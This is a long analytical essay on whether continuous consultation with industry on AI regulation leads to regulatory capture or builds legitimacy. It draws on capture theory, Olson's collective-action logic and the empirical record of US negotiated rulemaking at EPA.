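# Does continuous consultation on AI rules invite capture or build legitimacy?

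## What continuous consultation, capture and legitimacy mean

Continuous consultation is contact between rule-makers and outside groups that begins before an agency proposes a rule and continues through successive drafts and after adoption. Officials who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly work this way, talking to developers while they draft, circulating several versions of a text and reopening it when the technology changes. Supporters expect better-informed rules that more people accept, while critics expect the companies with the most staff and knowledge to end up writing the rules that bind them. Scholars had the same argument about railways, trucks and pollution long before AI regulation, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier debate.

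### From statute to rule

Legislatures usually write statutes in general terms and leave the detail to an agency. For example, a statute might require developers of powerful AI models to keep them secure. The agency then writes a rule that settles which models count as powerful, what "secure" means and who checks. The rule binds companies much as the statute does.

In the United States, agencies ordinarily consult the public on proposed rules through notice and comment, which Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The steps below come from the Act's text in the U.S. Code and the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013).

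1. The agency decides to act, perhaps because Congress ordered it to, or because someone petitioned or sued. Officials gather information through informal conversations with interested groups, and they may publish an advance notice that asks for views.
2. If the draft has large economic effects or raises important policy issues, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it on the President's behalf.
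3. The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority.
4. Anyone may send written comments. They go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking.
5. The agency considers the comments and then proceeds, changes the text or gives up. After a major change it may publish a supplemental proposal. After a minor one, or one that grows logically out of the first text, it can go straight on.
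6. OIRA looks at significant rules again. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, which answers the major criticisms. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if it is significant, and opponents can challenge it in court.

The agency has to base a rule on the data, arguments and expert opinion in the record, not on the number of comments for or against it. One commenter with good data can therefore outweigh thousands who only express a grievance. This is a sensible way to decide technical questions, but it favours whoever holds the data.

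The procedure is also slow. The Act sets no length for the comment period, but an executive order recommends at least 60 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. OIRA generally finishes a review within 90 days. A significant rule that uses the full 90 days at both reviews, 60 days of comment and the 60-day wait takes 300 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and read the comments. Agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. In April 2025 the White House told agencies to skip it when they repeal rules that the administration considers unlawful, but agencies have not abandoned notice and comment, as Feinstein and Walters report in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*.

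Other forms of consultation involve outsiders earlier or for longer. In negotiated rulemaking, a committee of affected groups and the agency tries to agree on the text of a proposed rule before notice and comment begins. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act is a voluntary text that companies can follow to show they meet their legal duties. Technical standards are detailed specifications written by expert committees, often with many members from industry, and meeting them may count as proof of compliance with a law. Advisory bodies are standing committees with a limited number of seats for groups, experts or companies, and officials largely control who sits on them.

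### Why AI rule-makers want to keep talking

The slow procedure is awkward for AI because developers may have replaced the models an agency studied by the time its rule takes effect. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, add that capabilities advance faster than evidence of their effects, that no single body can form an expert consensus, and that regulators rely on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. An official who wants to know whether a proposed safety test is feasible will probably have to ask someone who runs such tests, and repeat the question the following year.

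The same ignorance can also be a reason not to write detailed rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that detailed technology rules require, and that the largest firms will shape whatever rules they attempt. He would mostly leave AI to general law on harm, fraud and contract. Continuous consultation assumes that officials can get the missing knowledge from the people they consult without adopting those people's interests. Reiss (2014), writing on relations between agencies and industry, thinks this can work because close relations can improve an agency's information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences, while adversarial relations have drawbacks.

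### Capture

The critics' worry owes most to the economist George Stigler. His *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", contrary to a common view that governments regulate to protect the public. An industry wants things that only a state can give, such as subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new competitors and restrictions on substitutes. In return, it can offer political parties the votes and resources they need.

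Stigler's best evidence came from truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every American state had them, at a time when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Stigler found stricter limits where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. His other test, on occupational licensing, gave much weaker results, as he conceded. Later writers attached the phrase "regulatory capture" to his article, which never uses it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

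Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think those later writers found capture far too easily. Stigler had advised researchers to deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects, but every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss therefore use a stricter definition, under which capture exists only where an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

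A rule that industry likes is therefore not necessarily captured. Suppose a large AI developer welcomes a rule requiring safety tests that it already runs. The rule may burden smaller rivals, and the developer may be pleased about that, but officials may still have chosen it to protect the public, or by mistake. A critic who alleges capture has to show that the developer worked to bring the result about and that the public lost by it, which is hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss real cases. That seems acceptable for a historian judging an agency after the fact, but less so for an official designing a consultation, who has to guard against capture before any proof of it exists.

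Two of their distinctions matter for AI. The first is between weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but the public is still better off than with no rule, and strong capture, where the public would do better to scrap the rule or start again. The second is between the capture Stigler worried about, in which firms obtain regulation to keep competitors out, and "corrosive" capture, which leaves a rule softer, or its enforcement weaker, than the public interest calls for. A leading AI developer might want either of the last two, depending on whether it fears its rivals or its regulator more.

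### Information capture

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes information capture as control over a rule through information far more voluminous and complex than the message requires. This can happen without a conspiracy. US law requires an agency to consider all the input it receives but does almost nothing to make participants keep it short, so letters, calls, meetings, memoranda, formal comments and petitions for reconsideration pile up over the life of a rule. Groups with little money cannot keep up with the reading and drop out, which removes scrutiny that might have separated the important points from the padding. The party that remains can then control the rule by outlasting the others, without having to persuade anyone.

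Wagner argues that information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and the dominant party has no wish to manipulate them. Much of it would therefore not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Rules against improper influence do nothing about a developer that honestly submits 4,000 pages of test results, but a page limit might help, as might money for someone else to read them.

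Wagner's own cases are pollution and toxics rules, and her idea may not apply to AI. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets and found little support for the view that public comments alone produce information capture. Once they held length constant, business commenters cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But Wagner's idea also covers meetings and follow-up memoranda, which are what continuous consultation multiplies.

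### Three meanings of legitimacy

People who say that consultation makes rules legitimate may mean any of three things. The first is participant acceptance, which is approval of a rule by those who took part in making it. The second is outsider acceptance, which is approval by people who took no part. Surveys can measure both. The third is that the rule deserves to be accepted, which is a moral and legal question that a survey can't settle. Feinstein and Walters similarly distinguish "sociological" legitimacy, the public's belief that officials use their power in a justified way, from moral and legal legitimacy.

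Participant acceptance is the easiest of the three to obtain and the hardest to interpret. Companies that helped write a rule may approve of it because the process was fair, or because they got what they wanted. According to an old argument about co-optation, groups closely involved in a decision are also less likely to oppose it afterwards, whatever its merits.

Evidence on outsiders comes mostly from survey experiments. Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*, gave 2,138 Belgian citizens one of five versions of a newspaper article about an invented European rule that banned conventional plastic from food packaging. The versions differed only in who the agency had consulted. On a scale from 0 to 1, citizens rated the procedure at 0.35 both when the agency had consulted nobody and when it had consulted only business. They rated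 an open public consultation at 0.44 and a committee with a balance of business and citizen groups at 0.51.

None of this changed what citizens thought of the ban itself. Right-leaning respondents who approved of the procedure did accept the ban more readily than those who did not. But the researchers assigned the articles at random and only measured approval, so the link may arise because people who dislike a decision rate the procedure lower out of annoyance. The panel was also self-selected, and the rule was fictitious.

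Feinstein and Walters found a similar pattern in the United States, in experiments with 5,805 people. In one, participants read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering a higher retirement age for airline pilots, along with a description of the process it followed. Plain notice and comment raised opinions of the agency least. Outreach to groups that seldom comment raised them more, as did deliberation among opposed interests or among ordinary citizens. Participants in that study rated the agency, not the rule. There is decent evidence that consultation improves how outsiders see a procedure, but only thin evidence that it makes them accept a rule they dislike.

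### Who turns up

Organised interests are firms, trade associations and other groups with the staff and money to take part. Diffuse interests are shared by many people, each with too little at stake to bother. The economist Mancur Olson explained this difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and it does not depend on corruption or bad faith.

If a rule costs five firms €20 million each and gives 100 million people €2 each, its total benefit of €200 million is twice its total cost. But the firms have much more reason than the citizens to take part in a consultation on it. A firm that spends €200,000 on lawyers and engineers gains on average if they reduce the chance of the rule by more than one percentage point, because one per cent of €20 million is €200,000. This would be worthwhile even for a firm acting alone, and five firms can easily share the bill. A citizen stands to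 gain at most €2, which does not justify the time it takes to find the docket. Most citizens will never hear of the rule, and Stigler argued that finding out would not be worth their while.

If one citizen in a hundred gave 50 cents, together they would have €500,000, enough to hire people of their own. But as long as enough others give, each citizen gets the €2 without contributing, so each is better off keeping the 50 cents. If everyone reasons this way, there is no fund. Olson called this free riding. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers will have more influence over regulators than consumers do.

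The logic is strong, but citizens' groups do exist, some funded by people who give out of conviction and others by foundations. These groups are themselves organised interests, even when they speak for diffuse ones. Wagner observes that they do worst on detailed technical rules, which are hard to present as a danger that donors and journalists will notice. Much of AI regulation seems to consist of such rules.

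People not yet born are worse off than citizens who choose not to take part, because they cannot send a comment, join a group or give 50 cents, however much a rule will affect them.

### What each side predicts

If continuous consultation invites capture, we would expect duties on developers to weaken from one draft to the next, mostly on points developers had raised and often after meetings only they had attended. We would also expect small organisations to drop out as the rounds continued and the documents grew longer. Outsiders who learned who had taken part would rate the procedure no higher than no consultation at all, as the Belgian citizens did with the business-only committee.

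If continuous consultation builds legitimacy, the rules should sometimes change in ways that the firms with the most meetings oppose. Officials would correct errors while keeping the duty, for example by replacing a test that no laboratory can perform with a workable one. Companies would comply more fully than they do with comparable rules written without continuous consultation. Outsiders, including people who dislike regulation, would become more willing to accept both the rule and the way officials made it.

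Satisfied participants are consistent with both capture and legitimacy. So is an amendment that a developer requested, since the developer may have been right. The two accounts differ on whether the amendment harmed the public and on who was still taking part in the consultation at the last draft.

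## Deciding whether to negotiate a rule

Negotiated rulemaking, in which outsiders help write the proposed rule, is the most demanding form of consultation in American law. If close contact makes rules more acceptable, the effect should show up here. Supporters also promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, both of which researchers could measure.

### Harter's case

The idea of negotiating rules owes most to Philip Harter, an American administrative lawyer. The legal scholar Peter Schuck had suggested "structured bargaining" over regulations in 1979, as Schuck and Kochevar (2014) recount in *Reg Neg Redux*. In a 1982 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, Harter worked out how an agency could do it. He published the report that year under the title *Negotiating Regulations*.

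Reformers thought notice-and-comment rulemaking had turned into preparation for a lawsuit. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) describes their complaint that each side collected masses of irrelevant evidence, took an extreme position and used information defensively. Suppose a factory owner cares mostly about the deadline and a campaign group mostly about monitoring. Their written comments will probably suggest that they disagree about everything, but if they meet, they may find that each can give the other what it wants.

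Harter expected negotiation to be quicker and cheaper. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (Pedersen, Lubbers and Popper, 2023), he thought it mattered more that the parties would identify the real issues and find better solutions. He also expected them to see the rule as more legitimate, partly because they had worked on it and partly because it would be a better rule. This concerns only the participants' acceptance, and leaves open what people who took no part would think.

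He did not recommend negotiation for most rules. His six conditions for success were roughly these:

1. The agency can find out who the interested parties are, and a manageable number of people can represent them.
2. The issues are reasonably well defined.
3. No party can easily get its preferred result without negotiating.
4. There are enough separate issues for the parties to make trades.
5. Every party has an interest in a rule coming out, because the law requires one or because it could benefit them all.
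6. The parties are willing to bargain, which is unlikely if the rule threatens the existence of one of them.

The third and fifth conditions depend on what happens if the talks fail. A company that expects no rule if they fail has little reason to concede anything. Harter therefore wanted the agency at the table, with a negotiator who could tell the others what it would probably do without an agreement. He also wanted a neutral mediator, a requirement that everyone consent, and a promise from the agency to publish any agreed text as its proposal.

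Harter mediated at least eight of these negotiations himself. Pedersen and colleagues describe one on wood stoves in which he took the industry's representative aside and told him that the environmentalist was ready to give him everything he needed if he would just stop talking.

### The Negotiated Rulemaking Act

The Federal Aviation Administration first tried negotiated rulemaking in 1983, for a rule on pilots' flying hours. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and others followed, but they were unsure whether the law allowed it. Congress settled the question with the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 and made the Act permanent in 1996. The steps below follow the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) and Schuck and Kochevar.

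1. The agency may appoint a convener, who identifies the affected interests and helps it judge whether negotiation is appropriate. The head of the agency then decides whether negotiating is in the public interest. The Act's criteria largely follow Harter's. Only a limited number of identifiable interests should be significantly affected, and there should be a reasonable likelihood of a balanced committee that negotiates in good faith and agrees within a fixed time. The agency also has to be willing to put resources in and to base its proposal on the consensus as far as the law allows.
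2. The agency publishes a notice with the subject, the affected interests, the proposed members and a schedule. People then have at least 30 days to comment. Anyone who expects the rule to affect them significantly, and thinks no proposed member represents them, can apply for a seat.
3. The agency sets up the committee, with no more than 25 members unless the agency head finds that it needs more. At least one member represents the agency.
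4. A facilitator, whom the committee must approve, chairs the meetings. These are generally open to the public.
5. The committee looks for consensus. This means unanimity, unless the members unanimously agree on a looser definition.
6. If it succeeds, the committee sends the agency a draft. The agency then goes through ordinary notice and comment, and opponents can still challenge the final rule in court.

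The consensus binds neither the agency nor the members, and courts give a negotiated rule no extra deference. Negotiation is thus added to the ordinary procedure, and it saves time only if it shortens the later stages by more than the talks take.

Agencies normally choose whether to negotiate a rule, but Congress sometimes requires it. Since the 1990s, the Education Department has had to negotiate its student aid rules unless it finds that doing so would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

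### Did negotiation save time?

By the early 1990s officials were describing negotiation as a proven success. The Clinton administration's National Performance Review, a programme to make government more efficient, reported that negotiation had saved EPA up to eighteen months on a rule. The best evidence came from a 1992 study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong. They measured EPA rules from the day each entered the agency's internal tracking system to the day EPA finished it. The average was 1,108 days, while four negotiated rules averaged 778 days, eleven months less.

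Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, counted every negotiated rulemaking he could find in the Federal Register. Agencies had announced 67 by the end of 1996. They had issued final rules in 35, abandoned 13 and not yet finished 19. Over the same years they issued 47,603 final rules, so negotiated ones made up 0.07%. EPA had used the method most, with 12 finished rules.

| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
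|---|---|---|
| Kerwin and Furlong's full sample | 1,108 | 872 |
| Their 4 negotiated rules | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 finished negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same 12 plus 3 pending, as if finished at the end of 1996 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

Even in the 1992 study, the median negotiated rule took only four days less than the median rule of any kind. The average saving was eleven months, but it shrinks to about three when all 12 rules are counted and disappears when the three pending rules are included.

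The four early rules misled people because they were the quick ones. Judging by Coglianese's dates, they seem to have covered wood stoves, underground injection of hazardous waste, hazardous-waste permits and asbestos in schools, all of which EPA finished by the autumn of 1988. A rule on leaks from chemical equipment took 1,823 days and was finished in 1994. Another, protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days and was finished in August 1992, so a study published that year could hardly have included either.

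Coglianese also started counting later than Kerwin and Furlong did. He counted from the notice of intent to negotiate, which leaves out the months an agency spends deciding whether to negotiate and with whom. By his count the same four rules took 647 days, compared with 778 by theirs. If the other eight needed as much preparation, the average for all 12 is closer to 1,144 days, slightly longer than the 1,108 for EPA's rules in general.

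On the other hand, Kerwin and Furlong's figure of 1,108 for conventional rules may be too low. They could presumably time only rules that EPA had already finished, so their sample probably lacks some slow ones too. Coglianese conceded that repeating their study with later years included would have been better, but nobody had done so. The fairest reading is that negotiated rules took about as long as others. Similarly, the Education Department told the Administrative Conference that negotiation had saved no significant time, and a 1999 study summarised by the Congressional Research Service found no discernible effect on the interval between proposed and final rules.

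Negotiated rules also took more work. An early EPA report that Coglianese quotes found that managers who negotiated a rule gave it far more time than they gave an ordinary one. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that he spent 30 full days on the wood-stove rule, when written comments would have taken three. According to Freeman and Langbein, however, EPA claimed in a study of its first seven negotiations that it spent about half as much as usual on collecting data and answering comments.

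Negotiating was also expensive. Big businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and more than $250,000 on consultants and lawyers for each negotiation. An industry group could typically challenge a major EPA rule in court for $150,000 to $250,000, so companies that negotiated only to avoid a lawsuit were overpaying.

### Did it prevent lawsuits?

Coglianese found no analysis behind the claim that about 80% of EPA's rules ended up in court. He traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of EPA. Witnesses and members of Congress repeated it, as did newspapers, textbooks and a bestseller. Between 1987 and 1991 EPA issued 1,568 rules and faced 411 cases in the courts of appeals, a rate of 26% even if every case concerned a different rule. The rate was 35% for rules that EPA considered significant under the two main laws on clean air and hazardous waste. It reached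 57% only for "major" rules, mostly those costing the economy at least $100 million a year.

The National Performance Review had put the rate of court challenges to negotiated rules at 20%, based on an incomplete check of ten of them. Coglianese searched the court records for all 12 and found that opponents had challenged six.

| Negotiated EPA rule | Who sued | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in schools | A trade association that had signed the committee's limited agreement, two manufacturers and two individuals | The court upheld the rule |
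| Underground injection of hazardous waste | Chemical and waste-treatment interests and an environmental group, all represented in the talks | The court sent back one part |
| Reformulated gasoline | Oil companies, their trade association and a tank-truck association with no seat | EPA settled or made changes |
| Chemical equipment leaks | Dow Chemical and the chemical manufacturers' association, both represented | EPA settled and revised the rule |
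| Wood furniture coatings | Three chemical trade associations with no seat | Still in settlement talks in late 1996 |
| Drinking-water data | A water suppliers' association with a seat | The association withdrew its suit after talks |

Six out of 12 is a higher rate than 26% or 35%, but 12 rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If every negotiated EPA rule has the same chance of ending in court, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 21% to 79%. Even at the ordinary 35% rate, six or more of the 12 rules would end in court by luck about one time in five.

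It does count against the advertised rate, though, because six or more lawsuits would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 20%. The evidence suggests that negotiation did not reduce lawsuits as much as promised, but negotiation may have slightly raised or lowered their rate.

Coglianese admitted that the sample was small, but he thought the results fell so far short of what supporters had promised that it was reasonable to say negotiation had failed in its aims. He also answered the objection that agencies might have chosen unusually difficult rules to negotiate, arguing that they had picked easy ones. The selection criteria favour rules with few parties, no clash of fundamental values and a good chance of agreement, and EPA had kept its broadest and most contentious rules out of negotiation. This seems right, so a fair test would probably have made negotiation look worse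 than his did. He also checked that the 12 rules were not unusually weighty. Four were major rules, about the same share as in Kerwin and Furlong's sample. Opponents challenged three of those four and three of the other eight.

Lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a rule is good. Companies sometimes sue only to preserve their rights while they keep talking to the agency, as the water suppliers did. A lack of lawsuits could mean that industry got everything it wanted and those who lost couldn't afford a lawyer. Lawsuits also rarely stop rules. Coglianese (2002), in *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law*, combined several datasets and estimated that court review blocks EPA from acting in only about 0.5% of its rulemakings.

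### The gasoline rule

Reformulated gasoline was supposed to be the showpiece for negotiated rules. In 1990 Congress told EPA to require cleaner-burning fuel in smoggy areas. EPA brought together the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries and environmentalists, and in 1991 they reached what a trade newsletter described as a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". EPA published the final rule in February 1994, and within ten days Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had challenged it in court.

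They objected to EPA's plan to publish each refiner's individual baseline, which they considered confidential. EPA settled and agreed to release less. Another oil company, Fina, disputed its baseline, and a third, Amerada Hess, found an inconsistency between two of the rule's models, which EPA admitted and corrected. These disputes were not very serious, and ordinary rulemaking produces plenty like them.

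The tank-truck operators' suit was different. Their association, the National Tank Truck Carriers, represented about 200 companies that haul fuel for others, and it had no seat on the committee, directly or through anyone else. The rule made its members liable if the gasoline they carried for refiners failed the standard. The association argued that EPA had no power to regulate fuel transport and that the rule unfairly spared companies that carried their own fuel. EPA settled and promised to revise the rule. The negotiators had mostly been thinking about what went into the gasoline, and none of them had to transport it.

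Others who had not taken part in the negotiation also objected. Venezuela and Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners, and won. EPA revised the rule more than three years after issuing it. Drivers reported headaches and dizziness from MTBE, an additive refiners used to meet the standard, and newspapers later reported that it was in groundwater. The tank-truck companies could afford a lawyer and foreign governments could bring a trade case, but most drivers could do little except complain to a newspaper.

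A conventional rule on the same subject might well have gone just as badly, since Congress had ordered the new fuel. Harter and others blamed the statute for much of the trouble. Coglianese replied that conventional rules also suffer from bad statutes, so excusing only the negotiated ones would be unfair. Still, the case shows that negotiators can stand firmly by an agreement that is worth very little to everyone else.

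Coglianese thinks negotiation also creates new disputes. People fight over who gets a seat, as the chlorine industry did when it complained that it had been unfairly excluded from the drinking-water talks. Members fight over what the agreement means, including what its omissions mean. The gasoline agreement did not mention a second phase of limits on nitrogen oxides. The oil industry took the omission as a promise that there would be none, while EPA thought it left the agency free to act. A company that has given something up for a deal will probably be angrier at losing what it was promised in return than one that merely had its comments ignored.

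### Harter's reply

The Duke Law Journal printed Harter's answer alongside Coglianese's study in its *Twenty-Eighth Annual Administrative Law Issue* (1997). Harter thought the findings "meaningless". He pointed out that some agencies had published a proposal before they turned to negotiation, so counting from the first official notice would make the talks look far longer than they were. Coglianese replied that he had counted only from the announcement of intent to negotiate, and the dates he published support this.

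The objection about end dates is stronger. The chemical-leaks committee had already finished its work when Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, and EPA then folded the agreement into a much larger rule that took until 1994. Harter did not think negotiation was to blame for the delay. If we count only to the committee's last announced meeting in July 1990, which is generous to negotiation, the average for all 12 rules falls from 1,013 days to 898. That is 210 days shorter than the general average, but most of the gap disappears again once we add the roughly 131 days of preparation that the Federal Register dates leave out.

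The drinking-water negotiation is another doubtful case. It led to three proposed rules, but by 1997 EPA had finished only the one on collecting data. Coglianese counted the case as complete and said that this favored negotiation, because the water standards were still pending. Leaving the case out would lower the average only to 984 days.

Harter told Congress in 1996 that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency had issued "intact", which implies that the lawsuits arose because agencies departed from the agreement. That was true of some suits, such as the one water suppliers brought over a monitoring procedure that had not been in the proposal. But the wood-furniture rule is a counterexample, because the committee had agreed to a list of chemicals "of potential concern", and the makers of those chemicals, who had no seat on the committee, sued over the list.

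Harter's defence also doesn't help the official who has to choose. An agency that departs from a consensus is often responding to pressure that negotiation doesn't remove. It has to take public comments seriously, the White House reviews its draft, and Congress can change the law. Coglianese compares keeping a consensus together under these conditions to building a house of cards. Both the Bush and Clinton administrations took a close interest in the gasoline rule, and EPA added a companion rule that favoured ethanol. The oil industry regarded the companion rule as a betrayal, and a court struck it down.

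In 2000, Harter again attacked the way Coglianese had measured time and lawsuits. He added that the results hardly mattered because negotiated rules were better. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research and had offered no credible evidence that the rules were better.

Coglianese makes the stronger argument on speed and lawsuits. The quality of negotiated rules is harder to judge. Participants rate them more highly than conventional rules, but participants are not neutral. The best example of a good result, from Pedersen and colleagues, is the chemical-leaks rule. Without negotiation, EPA would probably have ordered plants to install controls on particular pieces of equipment. In the talks, the industry persuaded both the agency and the environmentalists that a programme for finding and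 repairing leaks could cut emissions further at lower cost, which is the kind of discovery Harter had hoped for. Yet the rule took five years, and two of the industry's representatives sued over it, partly because the industry had overlooked the provisions on compressors during the talks. Negotiation can evidently improve a rule without making it quicker to finish or less likely to be challenged.

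Most agencies have lost interest in negotiating rules. Pedersen and colleagues note, however, that the Education Department still negotiates all its higher-education rules and the Energy Department still negotiates its efficiency standards for appliances. The Education Department's six negotiated rules up to 1996 took an average of 415 days, well under half of EPA's average, but there is no comparable set of conventional rules to judge them against. Several of the six ended up in court, where student-loan companies accused the department of breaking promises it had made in the talks.

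### Which AI rules to negotiate

Speed is therefore a bad reason to negotiate an AI rule, because the process takes two or three years and the technology changes every few months. A better reason is that the agency does not know enough to write a sensible rule, and the people who do know have different interests and could each give something up.

A law might require developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents and leave the details to an agency. There are few such developers, so the negotiating committee could also include cloud providers, large business customers, security researchers and consumer groups. The parties could bargain over what counts as an incident, how soon a company must report it, what stays confidential and who may read the reports. A company might accept a shorter deadline in return for better protection of its trade secrets. A rule would come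 even if the talks failed, so nobody would gain much by stalling.

A rule on whether employers may use AI to reject job applicants would be a bad choice for negotiation. It affects almost every employer and everyone who looks for work, and 25 negotiators cannot represent them all. Many of those affected also see it as a question of principle and would not compromise on it in exchange for a longer deadline. A limit on how capable a model may be would also be a bad choice, because a developer could see it as a threat to its existence, which was Harter's reason for not negotiating. When a rule involves very many parties, an agency can still publish successive drafts without seeking unanimity, as the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did.

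The condition that there be few parties is awkward for AI. Having only a handful of companies with a great deal at stake makes negotiation easier, but Olson's logic predicts that industry will dominate in that situation. In the incident-reporting example, developers might readily agree on a narrow definition of an incident. The agency should negotiate only if some members of the committee would be harmed by a weak rule and know enough to recognise one. Otherwise it would do better to write the proposal itself and ask for comments.

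The gasoline case suggests a check before the agency publishes its list of members. For each duty in the rule, the convener can follow the product from the developer to the final user and identify who could be liable. With AI, that might include companies that adapt someone else's model, firms that host it, and small businesses that build it into their own products. These are the most likely equivalents of the tank-truck companies, and they may not know that anyone is discussing them.

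The agency can also make an agreement harder to undo. It can ask the White House reviewers for their objections while the committee is still meeting, and it can ask members to promise not to sue if the final rule matches the agreement. EPA's wood-stove committee did the latter, and Coglianese found no lawsuit over that rule. Such a promise does not bind anyone outside the committee, which is another reason to choose carefully who gets a seat.

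Finally, the agency needs its own draft rule and a date on which it will publish that draft if the committee has not agreed. This gives every member a reason to bargain and limits the damage if the talks drag on. It also stops a company that would prefer no rule from blocking one by refusing to agree.

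## Choosing who takes part

The tank-truck operators ended up liable for other companies' gasoline partly because nobody at the negotiation represented them. Any close consultation carries this risk, since an agency cannot talk at length with everybody. Whoever picks the participants affects which mistakes get noticed and whose approval the agency can claim afterwards.

### Granting and refusing seats

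In a negotiated rulemaking, the parties help the convener find the affected interests. According to Freeman and Langbein, EPA's negotiators often suggested others who should take part. EPA did not accept everyone who asked, usually explaining that another member already represented the applicant's interest.

The test is sensible because 25 seats are too few for every chemical company, but the agency decides what counts as the same interest. In the AI incident-reporting example, an agency might decide that a trade association of large developers can speak for a small firm that adapts their models. The developers and the small firm would probably agree about protecting trade secrets but disagree about who has to file the report.

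Critics of negotiated rulemaking worry that an agency could fix the result in advance by admitting only people who will agree to it. Refused applicants can still watch, comment and sue, but none of this lets them join the negotiations, and suing costs money.

The best evidence on how EPA filled its seats comes from the political scientists Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein, who interviewed about 100 of its negotiators. About 65% thought all the right interests had taken part. The others most often named environmental groups as missing, usually local ones, followed by small businesses and unions. They variously attributed these absences to a lack of time or money, resistance from EPA, or the absent group's satisfaction with things as they were. Some negotiators also complained about participants who contributed little or never turned up.

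Among environmental representatives, 42% called the decision to join difficult, compared with 23% of business representatives. (These shares probably include people with mixed feelings, since only 10% of all negotiators said it was simply difficult.) Kerwin and Langbein also noticed that smaller, poorer groups were afraid to refuse. These groups might have preferred to send written comments, which take less time, but they expected to suffer if the talks went ahead without them. A small charity may therefore accept an invitation without being enthusiastic about taking part.

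### Size and money

One of EPA's successful negotiations had 31 parties, more than the usual limit of 25. But a large committee does much of its work outside full meetings. Of the negotiators asked, 59% said their committee reached decisions through subgroups working with the full committee, 18% said through subgroups alone, and only 16% said through the full committee alone. In the negotiation on coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, everyone who answered said that subgroups alone had decided. More than nine in ten negotiators also said that the rule included results of informal talks.

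A committee seat is much less useful to a group that cannot staff the subgroups. A trade association can send an engineer to one meeting and a lawyer to another, while a consumer group with one specialist has to choose between them. An agency that wants a large committee for breadth should limit how many subgroups meet at once.

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act lets an agency pay a member's expenses if the committee needs that member for adequate representation and the member could not otherwise take part. About 13% of EPA's negotiators reported getting money from the agency. The payments stopped once EPA published the proposed rule, because Congress had barred it from funding "intervenors" in its rulemakings and EPA took this to cover anything after that point. Its committees also broke up then, although members could keep contacting the agency at their own expense. Small businesses and environmental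 groups were the most likely to report doing little or nothing at this stage. Freeman and Langbein recommend keeping the committee together until the final rule, which seems right, since a party with money can otherwise wait until the others have left.

Lack of information is a bigger problem than expenses. When Kerwin and Langbein asked what information people had needed, scientific and technical material made up 64% of the environmental groups' answers, about 25% of business's and none of EPA's. No environmental representative claimed to have had all the information they needed. The most common reason people gave for missing information was that somebody else had it and did not share it, which paying for travel does little to fix.

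### What the negotiators thought of it

Kerwin and Langbein's study is still the main evidence that negotiating a rule makes people more willing to accept it. They first telephoned 101 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations, including those on wood stoves, asbestos in schools and gasoline. They then put the same questions to 51 people who had taken part in six conventional EPA rulemakings, on subjects such as lead smelters, stormwater and oil refineries. They chose the conventional rules to resemble the negotiated ones in timing, subject, complexity and likely impact. Each person described one rulemaking and rated it from -5 (it could not be worse) to +5 (it could not be better), so nobody had to say which procedure was better.

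| | Negotiated rules | Conventional rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating of the process | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Benefits of the rule to one's own organisation | 2.0 | -0.1 |
| Quality of the scientific analysis | 1.6 | -0.4 |
| Economic efficiency of the rule | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| Ability of others to comply | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Share of available resources spent on taking part | 26% | 14% |

Negotiators also learned more from each other. When asked what they had learned, they named technical facts, the issues or other parties' positions in 62% of their answers, compared with 17% for people in conventional rulemakings. This gap slightly overstates the advantage of negotiation, because the 17% excludes another 33% of conventional answers that concerned EPA itself or the law. Still, 19% of the conventional answers were that the person had learned nothing, and no negotiator said that.

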